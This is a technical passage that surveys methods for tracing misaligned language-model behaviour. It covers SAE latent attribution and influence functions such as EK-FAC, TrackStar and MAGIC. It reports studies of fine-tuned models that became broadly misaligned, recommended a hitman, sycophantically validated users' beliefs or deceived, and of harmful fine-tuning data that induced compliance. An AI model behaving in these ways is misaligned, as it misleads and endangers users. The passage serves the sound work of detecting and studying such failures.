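Researchers studying emergent misalignment also have to choose what to compare. Earlier work at OpenAI found "misaligned persona" latents by looking for SAE latents that became more active after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that the latents that change most do not necessarily cause the misbehaviour. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

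Their method, published in December 2025, needs only the misbehaving model. They sample it repeatedly on the same prompt until they have one bad completion and one acceptable one. For each latent at each prompt token, they then estimate how much the latent contributed to a completion:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to a. The score δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d were reset to its average, using the same linear approximation as attribution patching.

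Suppose the activation along d is 2 above average and g · d is −0.5, so increasing the activation along d makes the bad completion more likely. Then δ is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the activation were exactly average, δ would be 0, even if the latent could strongly affect the completion. A gradient alone finds latents that could produce the completion, while δ favours those that were also unusually active on the prompt.

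Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the acceptable completion's score. If g · d is +0.1 for that completion, its δ is −0.2, and the difference is 1.2. Both completions follow the same prompt, so a is the same for both and only the gradients differ. A latent that makes both completions equally likely therefore scores 0. They average these differences over all prompt tokens and all pairs.

They tried the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and they used 35 pairs of its completions. The other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and they used 148 pairs. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. They subtracted each latent's direction in the misbehaving model, added it in a separate well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For comparison, they did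 the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models.

In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This is expected, because fine-tuning also changes latents unrelated to the bad answers, and choosing latents by their difference in activation gives those the same weight. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution's advantage to grow when fine-tuning covers more varied behaviour.

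The score, like attribution patching, can be badly wrong where the gradient isn't constant. It also uses the activation along a latent's direction but ignores the part of the SAE that determines whether the latent is active, so a latent can score high even when the SAE sets its strength to zero.

Activation differences are still useful for finding what fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Adding it back brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. They may therefore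 protect against misalignment, although losing one is not enough to cause it.

### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the highest attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies. It also had the strongest effect of any latent they added to well-behaved models, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The output words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the web texts that activate it most are emotionally charged political arguments. When they steered with it, the answers became aggressive and often violent in tone, so they named it the "provocative" latent.

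The shared latent suggests that telling a user to hurt someone and telling a user that a doubtful belief is right both draw partly on a general tendency towards over-the-top writing, even though they look like separate faults with separate causes. The steering results show that this tendency can produce either fault in a model that didn't already have that fault. They don't show how much of the original misbehaviour depended on the tendency. Measuring that would require removing this one latent from each misaligned model and observing the effect.

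### Where the contrasting run comes from

In all these studies, researchers could already recognise the behaviour they were looking for, because they knew where the cheese was, which statements were true, or which completions a grader would reject. Each study also had a second run without that behaviour. Mini and colleagues produced this run by moving the cheese, and Campbell and colleagues by changing the instructions. The newer methods of Merrill and Srivastava and of Dupre la Tour and Mossing take both runs from one model's varied responses to the same prompt, so researchers don't have to design a matched input.

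But this requires the model to behave both ways on that prompt. If it gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, researchers need about 10,000 graded samples to find a single pair. If it always deceives in some situation, they have no honest run to use. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which they had seen both outcomes, so their results exclude the most consistent deception. To study that, researchers would have to take the honest run from an earlier version of the model or from a prompt that demands honesty, and the two runs would then differ in more than whether the model deceives.

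## Influence functions: from a training example to a change in behaviour

Finding which training examples gave a network its behaviour requires comparing it with a second network trained on slightly different data. Patching can't show this because it compares two runs of the same trained network. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the resulting model sometimes recommended a hitman. Directly measuring how much each example increased the likelihood of that response would take 6,000 more training runs, each leaving out a different example.

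Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model, without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1974 paper by Frank Hampel in robust statistics, the study of how strongly an estimate depends on individual data points. Early applications were small; one from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters, according to *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which adapted the method to neural networks.

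### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z when the model's parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n examples. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. If z is given a small extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. If the extra weight moves the minimum to θ̂ + Δ, the gradient of the new objective must be zero there:

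∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small ε, Δ is small too, and the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian of R, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. In the second term, using θ̂ in place of θ̂ + Δ causes an error of about ε times Δ, which is negligible when both are small. This leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

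The behaviour f(θ) can be any number that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the log-probability of the answer about the hitman. It changes by about ∇f(θ̂) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z therefore changes f by about −I(z)/n, so a positive score means that giving the example more weight would increase f and removing it would decrease f. If f is the log-probability of a harmful answer, the examples with the highest scores promote that answer the most. Other papers use other conventions. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score means that the training example makes the prediction worse. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus sign.

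The gradient of the training loss, ∇L, is small for examples that the model already fits well, so these examples have little influence. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples, since the parameters move furthest in directions that barely raise the loss on those examples. The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f, then converts the movement into a change in f.

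Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. If ∇L is (1, 1), then H⁻¹∇L is (0.25, 2), so the second parameter moves eight times as far as the first. If ∇f is (2, −1), the influence is −(2 × 0.25 − 1 × 2) = 1.5. Leaving out the inverse Hessian would give −(2 − 1) = −1, which has the wrong sign. Koh and Liang saw the same kind of error in a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a given 7, though many of them made it harder.

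### Removing one number from an average

A simple test of the formula is a model with one parameter θ that fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 by squared error, (θ − x)². The best value of θ is their mean, 3. The behaviour f is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. At θ = 3, the gradient of the loss on 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the Hessian is 2. The influence of 6 is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3. There are four examples, so removing 6 should change θ by about −3/4. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −1.

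The prediction is too small because H includes the curvature from all four examples, while only three remain after the removal. With n numbers, the prediction is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. In more complicated models, the examples contribute different amounts of curvature, but each contribution usually becomes a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows.

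The gap widens again when several examples are removed at once. The influence of 3 is zero because it equals the mean, so the summed scores predict that removing both 3 and 6 will change θ by −0.75, but the true change is −1.5.

### Early tests

Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining. In a logistic regression model (a simple classifier whose training loss has a single minimum) trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But they retrained this network from its existing parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

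Koh and Liang also used the formula to find the cause of an unintended behaviour. They trained a classifier on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission. The data originally included 24 children under 10, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the others, so three of the remaining four children were readmitted, and the classifier then misjudged many children in the test set. Looking at its parameters didn't reveal why, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But on one misjudged child, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children made the wrong answer more likely, and the fourth made it less likely.

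In another test, two image classifiers correctly recognised the same fish. For the first, the influential training images were those with pixels similar to the test image's, and the fish among them mostly helped. The second was a neural network, and some of its most helpful training images were of dogs. Influence scores can therefore distinguish models that give the same answer for different reasons.

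### The assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. Deep networks usually violate all three.

Suppose the model for the four numbers predicts θ₁ + θ₂ instead of θ. The minimum is then no longer unique, because any pair that adds up to 3 minimizes the loss. Raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Retraining from different starting points can also end at different pairs, with or without the number 6.

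If training stops early, ∇R(θ̂) isn't zero, so the derivation drops a term that matters. Further training would then move the parameters even with no example removed. The loss may also have negative curvature in some directions, where the formula would move the parameters the wrong way.

To avoid these problems, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. With the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. They then add a small damping value λ to the curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse. In the model with two parameters, the predicted effect of removing 6 with a tiny λ is a drop of about 0.375 in each parameter, which gives the earlier total of −0.75. With λ = 1, the total is −0.6.

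### What the modified formula estimates

These changes make the formula computable, but it no longer approximates ordinary retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that it approximates another quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the notation used here, the PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimises

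(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum. The second term is the change in weight on z, as before. The third penalises moving far from θˢ. The first penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, using the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

Here y is the new output on example i, yˢ is the old one, and L is the loss as a function of the output. For squared error, Dᵢ is (y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the correct answer. In effect, the model is training on its own earlier predictions. It already matches them exactly at θˢ, so θˢ is a minimum of this objective when ε = 0, even if training stopped early.

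For removal, the PBRF describes the result of pushing the finished model to fit z worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula with G + λI is exact for this quantity when the change in z's weight is infinitesimal. The formula is still approximate for a full removal.

Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They removed single examples and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate. The table shows the correlations.

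| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual correlations are uncertain. For example, the correlation of −0.55 becomes 0.01 when they compare ranks instead of values. But the difference between the last column and the other two is large and consistent.

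Bae and colleagues also measured the sources of the mismatch with retraining. Most of it came from starting at the existing parameters, damping, and stopping training early. The linear approximation and the approximate inversion of the Hessian added much smaller errors. In a two-layer transformer, early stopping contributed the most. They consider the PBRF arguably more useful than retraining here, because retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer.

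Influence scores are reasonable for finding mislabelled examples, one of their suggested uses, but they need more care when someone wants to know what caused a harmful behaviour. A high score means that the finished model's behaviour is sensitive to an example, but a model that had never seen the example might still have learned the same behaviour from other data.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples for four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, by their influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had much larger effects than rewriting answers in random ones. The scores were therefore useful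 for finding examples that could change the behaviour, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of removing those examples.

### Noise and groups

Even exact retraining without one example can be hard to interpret. Two training runs on the same data give different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. Suppose this randomness makes the loss on a test question vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01, while removing one example changes the average loss by 0.0001. Researchers would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect.

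In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that every method they tested was much worse at predicting the effect of removing one example than the effect of removing many. They therefore relied mainly on the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and compare the ranking of the actual results with the ranking predicted by adding up the scores of individual examples.

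Removing one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If 100 documents state the same fact and any 50 are enough to teach it, removing any one of them has no effect. Each would score zero, even though the model wouldn't learn the fact if all 100 were removed. Redundant components cause the same problem in activation patching.

### Differentiating through training

Unrolling avoids the assumptions about the minimum by following the training steps. Suppose θ starts at 0 and takes one step towards the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the average loss is −6, so θ becomes 0.6. Without the contribution from 6, the gradient would be −3 and θ would become 0.3, a change of −0.3. The influence formula applied at θ = 0.6 predicts a change of −1.35, because it assumes that training has finished. Differentiating the training step gives exactly −0.3.

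With more steps, each later step alters the effect of the earlier ones. If training uses z once, at step k, in a batch of B examples, removing it changes the final parameters by about

(η/B)(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1})∇L(z, θ_k)

where η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and each H is the Hessian for that step's batch. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so after ten steps only 11% remains. In a flat direction, nothing fades. Unrolling can therefore account for when the model saw an example, which the influence formula ignores. This matters for language models, which usually learn from one dataset and then another.

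Exact unrolling works backwards through training and needs the parameters from every step. For a model with a billion parameters stored at two bytes each, saving 100,000 steps would take 200 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no case where it had been done on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature σ, the influence formula multiplies the gradient by 1/σ. For a segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies it by

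(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this is almost equal to 1/σ when σ = 1. When σ = 0.01, it is 9.5, while 1/σ is 100, because 100 steps aren't enough to move the parameters that far. As σ approaches 0, it approaches 10 instead of infinity. Damping with λ = 0.1 has a similar effect, so ordinary damped influence functions are roughly the case with one segment.

SOURCE repeats the influence computation for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which multiplied the computation by about six. In models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE usually predicted the effects of removing data better than the alternatives, particularly when training had stopped early or used two datasets in sequence.

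*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. To save memory, it keeps a few checkpoints and reruns parts of training to recover the steps in between. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so its estimates apply to one particular model and random differences between runs don't affect them. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than chance for the language model. The comparison somewhat favours *MAGIC*, since those methods estimate the average effect over many possible runs.

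Even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction, so MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of examples, and many standard training procedures don't. One solution is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but then the examples used in those steps get no scores.

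MAGIC's main drawback is that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, repeated for every behaviour of interest. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of repetitions by tracing weighted combinations of behaviours and estimating the individual scores from the results. Their largest language model had 92 million parameters. For language models with billions of parameters, researchers more often use the damped influence formula with approximations to the Hessian such as EK-FAC.

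## Computing and checking influence scores for large language models

The influence formula needs the inverse of a curvature matrix, and a language model's curvature matrix is far too large to store. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, has 16.8 million weights. Its block of the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 1,100 terabytes at four bytes each. EK-FAC replaces this block with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which together have about 34 million entries and take up 134 megabytes.

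### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC exploits the way a layer's gradient is built. A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by its weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights is then a table of every entry of a times every entry of g:

G = a gᵀ

If a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), the rows of G are (3, −1) and (6, −2). For a text of many tokens, G is the sum of these tables, one per token.

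1. Treat each layer on its own, ignoring any curvature that links weights in different layers.
2. Run the model over a sample of training text and record a and g at each token. For this step, draw the next tokens from the model's own predictions, because the averages then match the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
3. Average aaᵀ over the tokens to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix S. If a and g are statistically independent, every entry of the layer's curvature block is an entry of A times an entry of S.
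4. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, the directions that each matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching. The eigenvalues of the whole block are the products of one eigenvalue from A and one from S.
5. Rewrite G along these eigenvectors, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus the damping λ, and convert the result back.

In symbols,

H⁻¹∇L ≈ Q_A [(Q_Aᵀ G Q_S) / (Λ + λ)] Q_Sᵀ

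where the columns of Q_A and Q_S are the eigenvectors, Λ is the table of eigenvalue products, and the division goes entry by entry.

Suppose A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and S has 2 and 0.5. Their products are 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. A common choice for λ is a tenth of the average product, here 0.31. The method adds λ to each product, so it divides by 8.31, 2.31, 2.31 and 0.81. This damping reduces the weight of the flattest direction relative to the steepest from 16 times to about 10.

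These five steps make up K-FAC, an older method. EK-FAC adds a correction because a and g are rarely independent. Suppose that along one pair of eigenvectors, the squares of a and g are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the other half. Each averages 1, so K-FAC gives an eigenvalue of 1 × 1 = 1. But the average of their product is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to measure this average for every pair of eigenvectors, and uses the results in place of Λ.

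The correction may not be worth the extra pass. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences with and without it, the rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. The correction also does not fix the first step, which leaves out interactions between layers no matter how much data goes into the averages.

### Searching the training text

Once EK-FAC has multiplied the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian, a document's score is the dot product of the result and the document's own gradient. Computing the document's gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, as in training, so scanning a whole corpus would take about as much computation as training the model on it again.

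In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They covered only the MLP weights and held the attention weights fixed, so their scores miss any influence that acts through attention. To shorten the search, they ranked training sequences by the number of distinctive words shared with the query, then computed gradients for only the top 10,000. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a full scan. However, the filter discards any document that influenced the answer without sharing the query's vocabulary, and such documents would be among the most interesting to find.

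The other shortcut, query batching, needs no keyword filter. One pass over the training text scores many queries, so the method computes each training gradient once per batch instead of once per query. To fit the queries in memory, it approximates each query's gradient as a product of two thin matrices. With a rank of 32, a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 requires storing 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers per query instead of 16.8 million.

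Grosse and colleagues reported only a small error from this. In a small test by Sindlinger and colleagues, with 16 queries for each kind of grammatical rule, scores from query batching correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from two other versions of the method. Those versions compress the gradients in another way, so the disagreement doesn't show which scores are less accurate. The ten highest-scoring sentences were about as relevant with query batching as with the other versions.

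### What cheaper scores give up

Gradient similarity, the score that takes the least compute, leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly. This avoids the fitting step but can reverse a score's sign, as Koh and Liang found with handwritten digits.

Random projection shrinks each gradient to k numbers, each a sum of all the gradient's entries with random plus and minus signs. After rescaling, dot products between the shortened gradients equal the original dot products on average, so researchers can store the shortened gradients once and reuse them for every later query. They usually reduce both the rows and the columns of each layer's gradient matrix. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix might become 64 by 64, which has 4,096 times fewer entries.

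The projection also adds noise. With 4,096 independent random sums, two unrelated gradients of length 1 typically get a dot product of about 0.016 instead of 0. Among 300 million unrelated documents, the largest value would be nearly 0.1, enough to hide real but weaker influences.

TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025), combines projection with a rough correction for curvature. It scores a document by

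cos(R^(−1/2) P∇f, R^(−1/2) P∇L)

where P is the projection and R is the average of products between entries of the projected gradients. Multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks directions that are large in many gradients. R also includes the queries' gradients, so whatever the queries have in common, such as the format of a question, counts for less. Taking the cosine then ignores the length of both gradients.

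R approximates the Hessian only loosely, because it uses the actual next tokens rather than tokens sampled from the model. Ignoring gradient length stops a few documents with huge gradients from topping every list, but it can also favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues, who normalised all their scores this way, found that 22% of the top sentences for factual questions were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In return, TrackStar can search a whole corpus. Chang and colleagues ran it without a keyword filter on an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training text.

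### Sampling weights instead of inverting a matrix

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. Starting from the trained model, they take many training steps with random noise added and a pull back towards the trained weights. This produces a sample of nearby models. The Bayesian influence of a training example z on a behaviour f is

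−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

the negative covariance between the two quantities across the sampled models.

Suppose three sampled models have losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on a training example and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on a query. The covariance is 0.02, so the example's influence on the query's loss is −0.02. Giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss.

The sampling can replace the inverse Hessian because the sampled models spread out further in flat directions. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, the variance of the samples is 1/h, the same factor by which the ordinary influence formula multiplies a gradient. Kreer and colleagues show that the damped influence function is the first term in an expansion of their score, and that their score also reflects how the curvature changes nearby.

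The method works on any differentiable network and can score single tokens with little extra computation. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". But every sampled model has to process every training document and query. One speed test used 2,000 sampled models, 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With that many models, scoring a document takes 2,000 forward passes, which rules out searching a large corpus. On the largest models in the test, the method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, which has to estimate the curvature before it can score anything. EK-FAC does this only once, so with more documents or queries it needs less computation than the sampling method.

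On a small image classifier, Bayesian influence predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. On a language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models, and nobody yet knows how best to set the noise and the pull.

### Two libraries from 2026

Until recently, researchers often had to write their own software to use the newer methods. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar in *Bergson*, which also includes EK-FAC. They recommend the method that follows the training process most closely within the available budget. But MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training, and the developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final one. Outsiders can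 therefore use these two methods only on fine-tuning they run themselves.

Bergson also handles behaviours that can't be expressed as a formula, such as giving sinister advice. The researcher can sample several answers to a prompt and have another model grade them. Bergson then combines the answers' gradients, weighted by their grades, into a single query.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, concentrate on speed and memory. Their library often keeps a gradient as its parts, a and g, without multiplying them out. For 512 tokens in a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, the parts take 512 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 4.2 million numbers, against 16.8 million for the full table. The dot product of two gradients can also come straight from the parts, as the sum of

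(a · a′)(g · g′)

over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. With the earlier a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), and with a′ = (2, 0) and g′ = (1, 1), this gives 2 × 2 = 4, the same as multiplying out both tables. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so for long texts the full table is cheaper. The library estimates both costs for each layer and picks the lower.

Liu and colleagues used four H200 graphics processors to run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, twice the size of the one Grosse and colleagues used. They shrank a and g to 64 numbers each before estimating the curvature, and they scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, at 5.6 sequences per second. At that rate, a corpus of 160 billion tokens would take about 21 months.

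Claims about scale therefore depend on whether they refer to the model or to the text.

| Method | Largest language model | Training text scored |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | 10,000 sequences per query, after a keyword filter |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens |
| Gradient similarity and compressed EK-FAC (Liu and colleagues) | 110 billion | 512 sequences |
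| MAGIC (Quirke and colleagues) | 7 billion, training only small add-on matrices | 130 million tokens |
| Bayesian influence (Kreer and colleagues) | at least 2.8 billion | 400 sequences in the speed test |

### How well the scores predict retraining

The developers of both libraries compared several methods on the same models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on random subsets of its data and correlated the results with the predictions. Liu and colleagues removed 50 training sequences one at a time and replayed the training from the same starting weights each time. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a method ordered the effects perfectly.

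| Method | GPT-2, subsets removed | GPT-2, one sequence removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one removed | OLMo-3-7B, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | not feasible | not feasible |
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | not tested | 0.85 | not feasible | not feasible |
| AdamW-influence, random entries | not tested | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | not feasible |
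| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

AdamW-influence traces a training example's effect through the remaining training steps, accounting for the optimizer's update rule. Like MAGIC, it applies to a single training run.

The GPT-2 columns differ so much partly because they measure different things. The fine-tuning in the second test also lasted only 16 steps, which probably makes its effects easier to predict. In the first test, EK-FAC's correlation of 0.26 means its scores account for about 7% of the variation in the ranks. That is enough to pick out a useful group of examples from a large dataset, but not to determine which of two documents mattered more.

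On the model with 7 billion parameters, AdamW-influence with random entries took under three minutes for 64 queries and was more accurate than EK-FAC, which took nearly an hour. Some of the people who built dattri-LLM also developed AdamW-influence, so an independent comparison would be useful. AdamW-influence needs a record of the training run, so it can't replace EK-FAC or TrackStar for a model whose developers released only the final weights.

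Retraining has also supported the scores in a larger case. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity, then used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for retraining without a random 10%.

### Harmful examples that the scores missed

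Researchers also test whether the scores find training examples that a person would expect to matter. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the scores mostly did not. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, each paired with a compliant answer. For harmful answers that the fine-tuned models gave, they then checked whether the top-scoring training example was one of the 20.

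With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the methods were right 82% to 95% of the time. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, the best method was right 7.3% of the time on Llama-2, which is no better than picking at random, and 21.2% of the time on Mistral. In one case, a method traced instructions for insider trading to an answer about recycling paper. Comparing the model's internal activations on the two texts found a harmful example 97.7% of the time on Llama-2 and 96.0% on Mistral.

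The harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. Each harmful example may not have mattered individually, since an example that the others make redundant should get a low score. But redundancy would not explain why unrelated examples scored higher.

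Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that hadn't converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a large change in the parameters need not change what a model does. Their experiments can't show that EK-FAC would fail in the same way, because they used two other approximations, along with gradient similarity, and trained only small add-on matrices. In one test, the model had to name the emotion in a sentence, and they counted a score as correct if it identified a training sentence with the same emotion, but nobody had checked by retraining that those sentences were the influential ones.

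### Keyword search and removed material

Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a much simpler method, was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Ruis and others used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, that study found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

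These results don't show whether the model learned the fact from the passages that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to settle this by training one GPT-2-style model on the full text and another on the text without any sentence that had a chosen property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences must have made the difference on those items, apart from random variation between the two training runs. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences in the full text had the property.

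Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". To cancel whatever the two have in common, the researchers subtracted a training sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one. With the best method for each property, and the largest training text (up to 5.6 billion tokens), the share of the top ten that had the property was:

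- 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars");
- at most 51% for a rule about the order of words in questions, and for words like "anymore" that need a negative;
- 30% for reflexive pronouns;
- 35% for facts in a mixed corpus and 26% for facts in Wikipedia.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, where the two versions differ by one word, so searching for "himself" is enough. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else, including facts.

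That last result doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only "France" for BM25 to match, so it ranks any sentence about France as highly as one about Paris and France. BM25 did much better without the subtraction. An auditor investigating a model's answer often has no matching wrong answer whose score can be subtracted. For questions about reflexive pronouns or words like "anymore", the influence scores worked much worse without that subtraction.

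### Documents that teach a fact without stating it

Defenders of influence functions reply that a document can help a model learn a fact without stating it. A model might learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland partly from texts that mention Warsaw often, or from sentences about other capitals. If so, counting how many top-ranked documents state the fact is not a valid test of the influence scores.

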